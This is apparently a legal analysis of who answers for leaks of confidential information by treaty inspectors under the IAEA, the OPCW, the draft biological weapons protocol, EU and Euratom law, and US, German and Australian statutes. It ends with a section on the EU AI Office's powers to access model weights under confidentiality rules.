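Events in Iraq in 1991 prompted a long review of safeguards that led to the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. The IAEA's Board approved the model text in May 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces how a committee of governments wrote the text.

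An early draft contained only a general promise of a "stringent regime" for secrets. Japan objected that the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on the subject, and several governments made proposals about what should happen after a leak:

- Spain wanted the protocol to spell out the IAEA's own responsibility if it failed to keep a secret.
- Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws.
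- Brazil wanted the IAEA and the affected state to use all available means to act against the people responsible.
- South Korea wanted an independent commission, made up of a few states, to monitor the rules and check that inspectors followed them.

The committee adopted none of these. Article 15 of the final text requires the IAEA to have rules on handling confidential information, on the duties of its staff and on "procedures in cases of breaches or alleged breaches of confidentiality". The Board must approve the rules and review them periodically. IAEA officials had argued that practical measures would need constant updating and that governments should not write them into a treaty.

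That is a fair point about computer security, but it is less convincing about responsibility for a leak, which does not change when encryption does. A government that signs the protocol cannot tell from Article 15 who would investigate a leak or what would happen to the person responsible. The IAEA's Board endorsed a first set of rules in March 1997 and asked for a supplement, which followed in November. Under these rules, a state can have a document classified as safeguards confidential, and the IAEA may not declassify it without that state's consent.

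Germany's proposal was probably the most useful of the four. It would have given prosecutors in every member state a law to use, which the OPCW's rules do not guarantee. It would not have solved the problem Brazil raised in the same talks of how to prosecute inspectors who had already left the organisation.

### The responsibility clause

Paragraph 17 of the IAEA model, titled "International responsibility", covers any claim by one party to the agreement against the other for damage resulting from the implementation of safeguards. Such a claim "shall be settled in accordance with international law". The only exception is damage from a nuclear incident. Paragraph 16 protects the IAEA from that risk by requiring the state to extend to the IAEA and its officials whatever insurance or legal protection its own nationals have. The model gives the IAEA no similar protection from the cost of a leak.

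To be compensated under paragraph 17, a claimant must show that the IAEA broke an obligation and that this caused a loss. Such a claim can succeed, whereas the OPCW's liability exclusion defeats any claim against it over a leak by its staff.

According to Rosenthal and colleagues, when governments asked about leaks during the 1996 negotiations, IAEA officials cited paragraph 17 as the rule that would bind the organisation if it breached its obligations. This would make it difficult for an IAEA lawyer to argue that paragraph 17 does not cover the sale of a secret because the sale betrays safeguards and is not part of implementing them. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims 2000), a British study of the biological weapons draft, also observes that the IAEA acknowledges in its confidentiality rules that it could be liable for breaches by its staff.

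If an inspector sold the South Korean pellet process to a foreign competitor, the IAEA would say he acted for himself. Under the International Law Commission's articles, an organisation is responsible for what an agent does, even against instructions, but only if he was acting in an official capacity. A private sale probably does not qualify. South Korea would do better to argue that the IAEA failed to take every precaution, for instance by letting the inspector copy files he had no need to see.

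Under the IAEA model agreement, either side can also demand arbitration if the two cannot settle a dispute about the agreement's interpretation or application. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If one side has appointed nobody after 30 days, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. The tribunal's decision binds both sides. The clause excludes disputes over the Board's findings that the IAEA cannot verify a state's nuclear material, but it seems to cover a dispute about whether the IAEA protected a secret.

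South Korea would therefore be in a much stronger position than Britain is in a dispute with the OPCW, whose Confidentiality Commission can only make recommendations. The IAEA's immunity in national courts would not matter, because the agency agreed to arbitration when it signed the agreement. But the factory's owner would depend on the government as much as the owner of a chemical plant does.

### Iran's complaint

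No state is known to have claimed compensation under paragraph 17 for a leak. Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no case up to 2010 in which the IAEA had broken its duty of secrecy. Iran, which says the agency has broken this duty, has probably come closest to claiming compensation.

On 18 July 2016 the Associated Press described a document that appeared to set out Iran's plans to install advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from 2027. Iran had given the IAEA information about its future programme in its declaration under the Additional Protocol. *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* (Davenport, 2016) reports that Iran asked the IAEA in a letter to review how it gave experts access to secret information. The Financial Tribune reported that Iran's nuclear spokesman told state television that such documents contained industrial, commercial and security data.

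The IAEA (2016) replied that it strongly disagreed with any statement implying that it had leaked the declaration. Its short public statement does not mention an investigation or suggest another source. Several governments may also have known what was in the document, and one of them could have been the source. An American official said that the IAEA and the six powers that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had all reviewed Iran's research plans.

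Iran could have asked for consultations, taken the matter to the Board or demanded arbitration under its safeguards agreement. It was also provisionally applying the Additional Protocol, which supplements that agreement and relies on its provisions for disputes. In arbitration, Iran would have had to show that the document came from the IAEA and not from one of those governments. It would also have had to put a figure on its loss, which is hard when the leaked information is a timetable for a state programme with no commercial customers. In public, at least, Iran asked only for better procedures.

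The complaint grew broader over the next few years. In December 2020, after the press had reported on another confidential document, Iran's ambassador in Vienna said that his country would soon take legal action, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. In February, Iran sent the Director General the letter with thirteen proposals. It argued that breaches of confidentiality could engage the IAEA's legal responsibility and had caused commercial, technological and industrial damage. But Iran did not name a sum, cite the responsibility clause or ask for arbitration in the letter.

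Iran's argument in the letter about GovAtom, the website through which the IAEA distributes its reports on Iran, is stronger than its complaint about the centrifuge document. Iran said that more than 1,000 people from all the member states had access to the site, including some who no longer worked at their countries' missions. The safeguards agreement allows the IAEA to give specific information to the Board, and most member states are not on the Board at any one time. If Iran is right about the website, it would not have to find a leaker to prove a breach, because the IAEA itself distributed the reports. It would still have to prove that the wider distribution had caused a loss.

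The letter also proposes a Confidentiality Commission, citing the OPCW's as a model. This is an odd request from a government with a grievance, because Iran already had access to binding arbitration and the OPCW's Commission cannot bind the OPCW. Perhaps Iran was more interested in a permanent body that would keep the subject on the agenda. Arbitration would also have been risky for Iran, since the IAEA could have defended its reports by explaining why it needed to say so much about Iran's nuclear activities.

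Iran can also apply pressure by cooperating less. According to IRNA (2021), the state news agency, Iran's nuclear spokesman said in October 2021 that the country would review its dealings with the IAEA unless the disclosures stopped, although safeguards work would continue. Unlike a factory owner, a government can make such a threat, and it can do so at once without proving anything.

Confidential IAEA reports continue to leak. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said in Tehran in 2023 that he too was frustrated when they reached the press before their official release, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Frustrated at Iran Reports Being Leaked* (2023). On 13 November 2026 the Associated Press quoted a confidential report on the day the IAEA sent it to member states (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). That timing suggests, but does not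 prove, that many of the leaks come from governments. Paragraph 17 covers only claims between the IAEA and the state it inspects, so Iran could not use it to claim against a third government that passed a report to a journalist.

### The draft protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The draft protocol would have created an organisation with a Director-General, a technical staff and powers to visit laboratories and factories. The negotiators borrowed heavily from the Chemical Weapons Convention and put square brackets around wording they had not agreed on. Pearson and Sims compared the draft's confidentiality provisions, as they stood in February 2000, with those of the OPCW.

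| Subject | OPCW | Draft protocol, February 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| When the Director-General must investigate | A State Party alleges a breach, or he judges that there is "sufficient indication" of a violation | A State Party alleges a breach, or there is "indication" of a violation |
| Interim measures against a suspect | Once there is a prima facie case | At any time after the inquiry begins |
| Waiver of staff immunity | Serious breaches only | Any breach |
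| Organisation's liability for leaks by staff | Excluded | No provision in the confidentiality text |
| Access to a disputes commission | After reasonable attempts at consultation, with no time limit | After 60 days of unsuccessful consultation |
| Length of staff secrecy agreements after employment | Five years | Unlimited |

The draft protocol was stricter than the OPCW's rules on almost every point. It also required the organisation to record every access to confidential information and keep the record for ten years.

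Pearson and Sims supported a stronger Convention but thought some of this went too far. They wanted to restore the word "sufficient", so that the Director-General would clearly have to use his judgement before opening an inquiry. They also warned that one paragraph could be read as requiring a waiver of immunity after every breach, however small. On that reading, an inspector might have been taken to court for sending an email to the wrong address.

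The most important bracketed text concerned immunity. The draft allowed staff immunity to be waived, but negotiators had not agreed whether the same should apply to the Director-General or the organisation itself. A later proposal would have let the conference of member states decide on waivers in both cases. If the text allowing the organisation's immunity to be waived had survived, governments could have let a national court hear a firm's claim against the organisation for losing the firm's secrets.

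Pearson and Sims wanted to delete the bracketed words. They argued that an organisation whose members were considering a waiver would already have lost the trust it needed to function, and that mentioning the Director-General amounted to a vote of no confidence in him. The second objection has some force, but the first seems exaggerated. An organisation could survive an embarrassing court case about one lost production record. The OPCW has accepted from the start that Dutch courts may hear some claims over road accidents, and this has had no visible effect on its reputation.

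The negotiators may have left out a liability exclusion deliberately, since they were working from the Chemical Weapons Convention and copied several neighbouring paragraphs closely. The omission would have put the organisation in roughly the same position as the IAEA, whose liability to pay depends on general international law. But the draft did not create a right to compensation, and its confidentiality provisions had no equivalent of paragraph 17 to confirm that states could claim it.

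The disputes procedure gave firms slightly more recognition. A State Party could start the procedure if it thought a breach had harmed its "natural or legal persons", which includes companies. If 60 days passed without a satisfactory result, the state could take the case to a Confidentiality Commission, which would try to settle it by mediation, inquiry, conciliation, arbitration or other peaceful means. The text did not make the result binding, and a company still needed its government to act.

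Other bracketed passages reflect governments' worry about information spreading within the system. They had not agreed whether the organisation had to remove confidential material from its reports on visits and investigations before sending them to members. They also disagreed about which outsiders could see confidential data, and about the duties of observers an accusing state might send with an inspection. The unbracketed text required a state's explicit consent before an outside expert saw its information. Pearson and Sims objected that an organisation with few staff would depend on such experts, and that a state under investigation could keep them out by refusing consent.

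### What the drug companies wanted

Pharmaceutical firms had more reason to fear inspectors than most chemical firms did. A biotechnology plant's most valuable asset may be a microbe that the company has spent years altering to produce a drug in large quantities. A swab from a fermentation tank could pick up enough living cells for a competitor to grow its own supply. Companies also worried that news of inspectors searching a vaccine factory for germ weapons might frighten customers, even if the inspectors found nothing.

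PhRMA, the main trade association of the large American drug companies, opposed routine visits to factories. It accepted that inspectors might have to investigate a site under serious suspicion, but it wanted governments to vote in favour first. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. PhRMA also wanted the company, not the inspectors, to decide what counted as confidential.

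The companies' demands focused on keeping secrets from inspectors more than on compensation after a leak. This priority made sense, because a successful drug can earn billions of dollars and no government was likely to promise that much for a stolen microbe. But a firm that expects no compensation has good reason to resist access, so the lack of it probably made the negotiations over visits harder.

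In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol. Its negotiator said the draft would endanger national security and confidential business information, and would do little to catch countries that cheated. The talks collapsed, and governments never adopted the text. A compensation fund might have answered part of the objection about business secrets, but would not have changed the American view that the inspections would not work.

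In December 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's mandate lists seven subjects, including compliance and verification, but not liability or compensation for leaks, though members could raise these under verification. Members have disagreed for years about whether the Convention should have binding verification, so they have probably given little thought to who would pay if an inspector leaked a company's secrets.

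## United States law: the government can be made to pay

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of October 1998, a firm that loses a trade secret through an OPCW inspection can sue the United States government. The OPCW still owes nothing because of the liability exclusion. The government compensates the firm and then tries to recover the money from the people responsible.

Under section 6713 of the U.S. Code's title *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, a firm can claim against the government for a taking of its property or for a tort, which is a civil wrong such as negligence or the misuse of a trade secret.

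### Claiming for a taking

The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. An ordinary claim might fail because an inspector who sells a firm's process doesn't work for the US government, or because he sells it for his own benefit.

The Act tries to remove both obstacles. It covers takings by any OPCW officer or employee, including inspectors, and by US officials carrying out the treaty. It also treats anything they do under the treaty, or "under the color of" it, as an act of the United States for a public purpose.

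The case goes to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the federal government. A federal district court can also hear it if the claim is for $10,000 or less, but few trade secret claims are that small.

The firm must notify the US National Authority at least a year before it files suit. President Clinton gave that role to the State Department in June 1999. If the firm files early, the court puts the case on hold. The year does not count towards any time limit for suing. During that year, the State Department must pursue whatever diplomatic and other remedies it considers necessary and appropriate. These include the remedies in the Convention, so the department could take the case to the Confidentiality Commission.

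The delay is annoying for the firm, but the incentives behind it are good, because the US Treasury may have to pay if the State Department gives up. The British foreign ministry, by contrast, would save itself trouble and lose no money if it decided not to quarrel with the OPCW over a stolen customer list.

In court, the firm must first make a prima facie case that an OPCW official or inspector, acting under color of the Convention, caused the unauthorised disclosure or taking of its proprietary information. The government must then disprove it. According to the U.S. Code, the court should consider the information's value, significance and availability, and how far it rests on patents, trade secrets or other protected intellectual property. It should also consider "the emergence of technology elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection".

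That last factor matters because the firm is unlikely to have seen the sale. It may well be able to show that a competitor abroad started using the same unusual catalyst a year after the inspectors came. This is not conclusive, since competitors also develop processes themselves and hire each other's engineers. But once the court accepts the prima facie case, the government has to show that the competitor got the process some other way, and most of the evidence will be in files the government does not control.

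### Claiming for a tort

Federal district courts hear tort claims over the acts or omissions of US or OPCW staff. The firm can rely on the Constitution, federal law or the law of an individual state. It does not have to give a year's notice, but it has to prove its whole case because the Act does not shift the burden of proof.

A tort claim probably suits carelessness better than a takings claim does. The tort clause expressly covers omissions, while the clause on takings refers to the "action" of an OPCW employee, although the rule on proof also mentions omissions. If an inspector forgets to encrypt a laptop and a thief reads the firm's files, this is more naturally called negligence than a taking for public use.

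In both kinds of case, the government gives up sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent. The firm's claim against the government therefore does not depend on whether the Director-General waives the inspector's immunity.

The tort clause allows courts to hear claims about torts by OPCW staff, but it does not expressly make the United States responsible for those torts. A government lawyer could therefore argue that the firm must show wrongdoing by an American official. I don't expect that argument to succeed, because the section is titled "Civil liability of United States" and includes rules for recovering money the Treasury has paid for torts by OPCW staff.

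A firm does not have to be American to bring a claim against the government under the Act. The Act also bars the government from requiring a firm to give up constitutional rights connected with the Convention in return for a federal contract or benefit, so a defence contractor cannot be required to waive a future claim for a taking.

### Getting the money back

The Act makes it US policy to recover everything the Treasury pays out because of OPCW staff. It provides for three kinds of lawsuit:

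- The Attorney General can sue a foreign state in Washington if one of its nationals leaked the information as an inspector, at that state's direction or behest, and the state refuses to reimburse the United States.
- The Attorney General can seek reimbursement for any inspector's actions in international tribunals and in the courts of the inspector's home country.
- An American citizen or firm can sue the foreign person or company that acquired or used the stolen property.

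The third would often be the firm's best option. It does not require a year's notice, and the rival may have more assets at stake than the inspector. But a judgment is worth little if the rival has no property that an American court can reach.

The Act also imposes sanctions, all of which depend on a finding that the United States is liable.

| Target | Reason for sanctions | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
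| OPCW employee | The United States is liable for what he did or failed to do | Ten years |
| Foreign person or company | Knowingly assisted, encouraged or induced him to disclose American business information | Ten years |
| Foreign government | The President finds persuasive information that it did the same | Five years |

People and companies under sanctions cannot buy American arms, borrow from American banks or get support from the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports. Their aircraft lose landing rights, and the President must block their property in the United States. Sanctioned governments lose arms sales, military financing and most foreign aid, but these sanctions do not block their property.

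Some of these sanctions would have little effect on a chemist who inspects factories, since he is unlikely to buy missiles or run an airline. Freezing his property would hurt him more, as would a visa ban if he leaked the information wilfully. The visa ban also covers his spouse and minor children, people who traffic in the stolen information, and the senior officers and controlling shareholders of companies involved in the disclosure.

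The ten-year sanctions apply even without bad intent, so an honest inspector whose lost laptop cost the United States 40 million dollars would face them. The Act lets the government suspend them if he repays the full amount, which he almost certainly could not do. The President can waive sanctions on a foreign government for national security reasons but has no similar power to waive them for the inspector. That seems too harsh and might discourage good people from inspecting American plants.

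The sanctions are also linked to liability, so if the government settled with the firm before a court ruled, a sanctioned company could argue that nobody had held the United States liable. Separately, section 6713 still bases one of the sanctions, the ban on exporting controlled technology, on sections of the Export Administration Act of 1979 that Congress repealed in August 2018.

### What the Senate demanded in 1997

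The United States began to protect its firms before it joined the Convention. The Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, approved this one by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997 and attached 28 conditions that bind the President. In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) promised to implement them.

In Condition 16, the U.S. Senate (1997) required the President to notify Congress within 30 days of receiving persuasive information that an OPCW employee had wilfully disclosed American business secrets and caused an American person or firm a loss. The President then has 270 days to certify that the Director-General has waived the employee's immunity. If he cannot, the United States must withhold half of each annual contribution to the OPCW's regular budget.

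The withholding ends when the President certifies either that the Director-General has waived immunity or that the injured American is satisfied with the outcome. A second part of the condition, for breaches involving both a State Party and the OPCW, sets the same deadline and penalty but requires the Confidentiality Commission to take up the breach. Read literally, the condition could cost the OPCW the whole American contribution if the certifications under both parts were missed.

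Condition 22 capped the annual US assessment at 25 million dollars, with adjustments for inflation from 2000. At the original cap, withholding half would cost the OPCW 12.5 million dollars a year, or 50 million over four years, for one leak, despite the liability exclusion. The firm would receive none of that money.

The 270-day deadline fits badly with the OPCW's own rules on waivers. A Director-General acting in good faith could easily need more than nine months to complete an investigation, consultations and a possible appeal. He would then face a large budget cut because he gave the suspect a fair hearing.

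The OPCW might respond by taking away the United States' vote, since a State Party can lose its vote if it falls behind on its contributions. The treaty allows an exception if the reasons are beyond the State Party's control. In Condition 20, the Senate argued that American contributions are beyond the President's control because only Congress can authorise them, so the United States should keep its vote.

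Several other conditions try to prevent leaks or detect them early:

- Condition 3 demanded an independent oversight office at the OPCW to check each year that staff stored and handled confidential information securely. It also had to protect people who complained from reprisals.
- Condition 18 requires that samples taken in the United States stay there for analysis, which limits the number of foreign laboratories that could copy an American product.
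- Condition 28 requires a warrant when a firm refuses an inspection. For a routine inspection of a declared site, an administrative warrant is enough, while a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

### A process worth 40 million dollars

Suppose a chemical plant in Texas has a secret process worth 40 million dollars. An OPCW inspector reads the details during a visit in March 2027 and sells them to a foreign rival. In May 2028 the rival starts selling a product with the same rare impurities as the Texas plant's. The firm notifies the State Department on 1 June 2028 and can file its claim for a taking a year later.

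The firm must first connect the rival with the inspector. The Director-General's full report would help, but it would go to the US government, the likely defendant, so the firm would depend on its opponent for the best evidence. If the report shows that the process leaked from a foreign ministry that had received the American declaration, the claim fails, because the Act covers only OPCW and US staff.

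The government could then argue that a secret sale for private profit was not done under color of the Convention. American civil rights law uses a similar phrase for officials who abuse their powers. The firm could reply that the inspector saw the process only because the treaty gave him access. The firm has the better argument, since the Act would do little about deliberate leaks if it excluded every corrupt act.

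The firm's claim would be harder to make if the inspector had left the OPCW before the sale, because the clause on takings mentions officers and employees, while the visa ban expressly includes former ones. The firm would have to show that the taking happened when he copied the process, while he was still an inspector.

The court must then value the loss. The Act does not set a method, so both sides would bring experts. The Texan firm can still use its process and has lost only its secrecy. If the process is worth 10 million dollars now that a rival has it too, compensation might be 30 million.

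If the firm wins, the Treasury pays it 30 million dollars and the government then tries to recoup the money. Suppose the inspector has 300,000 dollars in an American bank and the rival owns a warehouse in Houston worth 5 million. The President can block both assets, but the Act has no procedure for transferring blocked property to the Treasury, so the Attorney General may need a separate court judgment. Even if the government recovers the full value of both, taxpayers lose 24.7 million dollars.

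The rival might pay the rest to end the sanctions. A company that needs American banks and technology has good reason to, but one that sells only in its home market might prefer to wait ten years. If the rival bought the process through a middleman and didn't know where it came from, the sanctions would not apply to it. The inspector's own country owes nothing under the Act unless he acted at its direction or behest.

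The inspector could also be imprisoned for up to five years under a separate confidentiality section of the U.S. Code, which expressly applies to OPCW employees. Offenders also forfeit property to the United States, not to the firm. A prosecutor would probably still want a waiver of immunity first.

Condition 16 might help to obtain that waiver, but paying the firm could weaken the condition's effect. Once the Texan firm has its 30 million dollars, it may tell the President that it is satisfied. He could then certify this and restore the American contribution without any waiver from the OPCW.

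### Germany and Australia

Germany chose a simpler version of the same idea. The government's bill (Deutscher Bundestag, *Ausführungsgesetz zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen*, 1994) makes the German state liable if a member of an inspection team harms somebody, under the same rules that would apply to harm by one of Germany's own officials. The claim goes first to the Federal Export Office, or to the regional defence administration if the inspection was at a defence site. The claimant can then sue in the ordinary courts.

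The bill extends this liability to harm that team members cause outside their inspection work. That would help a German firm answer the objection that the inspector was acting privately when he sold its process. The firm could still have difficulty if he sold the process long after the team had finished, because the bill defines the team by a particular inspection.

The German clause is fair because the state that accepts the risk also forces firms to admit inspectors and supervises the visit. The bill makes refusal punishable by fines or, in some cases, prison. Inspectors cannot give orders to a firm, so the leader of the German escort does.

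The German bill has no counterpart to the American sanctions, year's notice or shifting burden of proof. It also creates no special offence for inspectors who leak secrets, though other criminal law might apply. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2024) amends the resulting Act, which it dates to August 1994.

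Australia took nearly the opposite approach. Its *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for Australian officials, consultants and national inspectors to disclose information about other people's affairs without permission. The offence also covers former officials, and Australian citizens can commit it abroad. But OPCW inspectors are not on the list of people it applies to.

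Section 103 of the Australian Act also provides that nothing in the Act makes Australia liable for what the OPCW or its inspectors do when implementing the Convention there. A firm could still bring a claim under another Australian law, if it found one that applied. The Act does have a section on compensation for damage to electronic equipment in connection with warrants, so a firm could have a clearer claim for a damaged computer than for the disclosure of confidential information stored on it.

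### How far firms have a remedy

When an inspector leaks a firm's secrets, the firm has no remedy against the OPCW, but it may have one against its own government. An American firm has a serious claim, and a German firm should have one too if the 1994 Act kept the bill's clause. The British government can prosecute some leaks but has not promised compensation, and an Australian firm appears to be little better off than the British owner of the thiodiglycol plant. Most of the Convention's roughly 190 other members may resemble any of these countries, so a firm has to check its own country's law before the inspectors arrive.

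Making the host state pay first helps the firm, which gets a solvent defendant in a court it can reach. The state then has the diplomatic standing to pursue the OPCW or another government. The cost falls on taxpayers, who benefit from the treaty, rather than on the one company harmed by the breach.

The weakness is that the state with the most inspected industry carries the most risk, while the OPCW, whose security may have failed, pays nothing. The Senate's threat to withhold contributions partly corrects this, but only a large contributor can make such a threat effectively. Losing half of Malta's contribution, for example, would barely affect the OPCW's budget. Smaller states could get more protection by agreeing in advance to share the cost of each other's claims, which would also give all of them a reason to care how well the OPCW guards its files.

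## European Union law: a public body that can be ordered to pay

In the United States, a firm sues its own government over an OPCW leak because it has no claim against the OPCW. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, also inspects companies and learns their secrets, but a firm harmed by a leak can sue the Union directly.

### The rule

Article 340 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2008) requires the Union to "make good any damage" that its institutions or staff cause while performing their duties. It makes no exception for breaches of confidentiality. According to EUR-Lex, only the Union's own courts can hear these claims, so a firm cannot sue the Union in a national court. The firm does not need its government's help to sue, and it does not have to be European.

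The same rule covers inspectors from the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), who check civil nuclear material in the Union alongside the IAEA's inspectors. Article 188 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes Euratom liable in nearly the same words. Under that article, the staff rules govern the staff's own liability to Euratom, so Euratom may have to pay first and then try to recover the money from the inspector. The Court of Justice hears these claims too, as a judgment on BAILII sets out.

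The owner of a German fuel factory that used the same secret pellet process as the South Korean one could sue Euratom if a Euratom inspector left the drawings in a taxi. If an IAEA inspector did the same in South Korea, the owner there would have to persuade its government to bring the claim.

Article 194 of the Euratom treaty also requires every member state to treat a leak of protected information as an offence under its own secrecy laws, and to prosecute a suspect within its jurisdiction if the Commission or another affected state asks. Germany later wanted the same rule for the IAEA.

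### The conditions

A claimant has to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives rights to individuals, actual damage, and a causal link between the breach and the damage. These conditions are hard to meet. Agence Europe's *Restructuring of Banca Tercas, Banca Popolare di Bari's claim for damages dismissed* describes a bank that lost its claim for damages over a 2015 Commission decision, even though the Commission had wrongly treated a rescue payment as unlawful state aid.

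Whether a breach is serious enough depends largely on how much discretion the institution had. Breaking the rule may be enough if it had little or none, but if it had a difficult judgement to make, the claimant has to show that it clearly and gravely exceeded the limits of its discretion. A firm should therefore find it easier to win when an official hands a secret to a competitor than when hackers steal it from the Commission's network. The official had no discretion to disclose the secret, but reasonable people can disagree about how much security is enough.

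Liability also depends on whether the employee was performing their duties. In *Sayag v Leduc* (1969), a Euratom engineer crashed his own car while driving visitors to a nuclear site. The Court of Justice held that the Community was liable only for acts that were a necessary extension of its institutions' tasks, and that driving a private car was not one except in unusual circumstances. If a work trip in the engineer's own car did not qualify, an inspector's covert sale of a trade secret probably doesn't either. The secret's owner would then have to argue that the institution itself was at fault for making the sale possible.

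### Adams v Commission

The leading case on leaks began in February 1973, when Stanley Adams, a Maltese manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, wrote to the Commission. He said Roche was breaking competition rules in the vitamin market, and asked the Commission not to reveal his name. He then supplied internal documents, and later left the company and moved to Italy.

In October 1974 Commission officials investigating Roche gave its staff photocopies of some of these documents. The officials had removed the marks they thought might identify the source, but Roche worked out that it was Adams. The next month a lawyer for Roche told the Commission that the company was considering criminal charges against the informant. The Commission did not warn Adams. Swiss police arrested him on 31 December when he crossed the border, and held him until March 1975. His wife killed herself while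 he was in custody. A Swiss court later convicted him in his absence of economic espionage and gave him a one-year suspended sentence.

Adams sued, and the European Court of Justice (1985) ruled on 7 November 1985 that the Commission had broken its duty of confidentiality. The treaty's secrecy rule specifically mentioned information about companies, but the Court held that it also protected a person who volunteered information on condition of anonymity. The duty did not end when Adams left Roche. The Commission had given Roche the means to identify him and then failed to warn him of the danger.

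The Commission also argued that Adams had missed the five-year time limit for suing. The Court rejected this argument because Adams did not discover until late how Roche had identified him. This part of the ruling could help a firm that loses customers for years before learning that an inspector sold its customer list.

But the Court awarded Adams compensation for only half of his damage because he had been careless too. He had not told the Commission that the documents could reveal who had supplied them, although he was in the best position to know. He had not asked the Commission to keep him informed of how it was using them, and he had gone back to Switzerland without checking whether it was safe.

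*The price of whistle blowing*, a 2012 article on the case, calls the decision flawed. The Court's first criticism of Adams seems fair, because an insider knows who received each document. Its criticism of his return to Switzerland is harder to defend, because the Commission knew that Roche was considering charges and Adams did not. The Commission could therefore have prevented the arrest more easily than he could.

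Adams also waited a long time for compensation. The Commission had made him a voluntary payment of £25,000 in May 1980, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 07 February 1984 vol 53 cc557-8W* (1984). The Court's judgment did not set a sum and gave the two sides nine months to agree on one. Seven months after the judgment, the Commission was still studying the details of his claim (Hansard's *HC Deb 09 June 1986 vol 99 c36W* (1986)).

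### Leaked investigation files

The European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF), part of the Commission, investigated Eurostat, the Union's statistical office, while Yves Franchet and Daniel Byk were senior officials there. Information about the investigation reached the press, and the two men sued. According to FRA's *CJEU*, a case summary from the Union's fundamental rights agency, they argued that the leaks had breached their rights to good administration and to be presumed innocent.

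The Court of First Instance (2008) found that OLAF and the Commission had both wrongfully passed on information. It ordered the Commission to pay the men 56,000 euros. The Commission also had to pay their costs and decided not to appeal, as *The Judgment of the Court of First Instance in the Case Franchet* notes.

The court's approach to proof may be more useful to a firm than the sum suggests. Claimants normally have to prove that the institution caused the harm. But if the harm could have had several causes, and the institution was best placed to show which one it was but produced no evidence, the court can resolve the uncertainty against the institution. This could help the owner of a stolen process, who would struggle to prove the cause because the body that may have leaked the file also holds the records of who opened it.

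A more recent case began in May 2020, when OLAF issued a press release accusing a Greek researcher of fraud in a project to which the Union had given about 1.1 million euros. Agence Europe's *EU General Court orders European Commission to pay Greek scientist €50,000* (2025) reports that, more than five years later, the court ordered the Commission to pay her 50,000 euros. The money was for distress and harm to her reputation, according to MLex's *Greek scientist wins damages in privacy case at EU's General Court* (2025).

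### Could a firm prove its loss?

These cases are a poor guide to how much a court would award for a leaked trade secret, because a judge can choose a reasonable sum for distress without calculating anything. A chemical company claiming 20 million euros in lost profits has to show which customers it lost, how much profit they would have brought and why they left. If a rival had also cut its prices or built a better plant, the Commission would argue that the customers would have left anyway.

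In *Idromacchine v Commission* (2011), the Commission had published a decision on aid to a shipyard that included damaging information about an Italian tank maker that supplied the yard. The General Court held that this broke the duty of professional secrecy and awarded the tank maker 20,000 euros for harm to its reputation. It rejected the claim for lost business because the company had not proved that the publication caused the loss.

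Holcim, a cement company in Romania, was less successful. It sued the Commission for refusing to disclose information about emission allowances (permits to release greenhouse gases) that it said were stolen from it, and for blocking transactions in them. The Court of Justice dismissed its appeal in 2016 (New Law Journal's *Holcim (Romania) SA v European Commission*). The case did not concern a leak, but it shows that a company can suffer a theft and still fail to win compensation from the Union.

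The owner of a secret process would have better evidence than the tank maker if its rival's product contained the same rare impurities. The owner would still have to value the process. The court can appoint experts or, as in *Adams*, leave the two sides to negotiate the amount. A firm with a strong case on everything except the amount might do quite well in negotiations, because the Commission would already know that it had lost on liability.

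Firms can sometimes stop a disclosure before it happens, which is easier than putting a value on it afterwards. Stuart, in *Akzo Chemie BV and Akzo Chemie UK Ltd. v. Commission*, describes how the Commission took documents from Akzo's offices after a complaint by another company, ECS. Akzo told the Commission which documents were confidential, but the Commission gave ECS some of Akzo's papers. In 1986 the Court of Justice annulled the decision to hand them over, because the Commission should first have given Akzo the chance to challenge it in court. The chance to go to court first protects a firm against official disclosures, but not against theft or an inspector's carelessness.

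### Access to AI models

The Union can already inspect advanced AI. Its AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that provide them. *Article 92* of the Act allows the office to evaluate a model if the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a provider that refuses.

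The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows the Commission to ask for the model weights, the computers that host the model, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission may not need to take a copy, because evaluators could study the weights on the provider's machines, much as OPCW inspectors can read a plant's most sensitive documents on site.

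*Article 78* requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with effective cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The duty of confidentiality has an exception for disclosures that EU trade secrets law permits, such as those that reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. An evaluator who exposed a dangerous cover-up might therefore have a defence that OPCW inspectors do not have under the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality.

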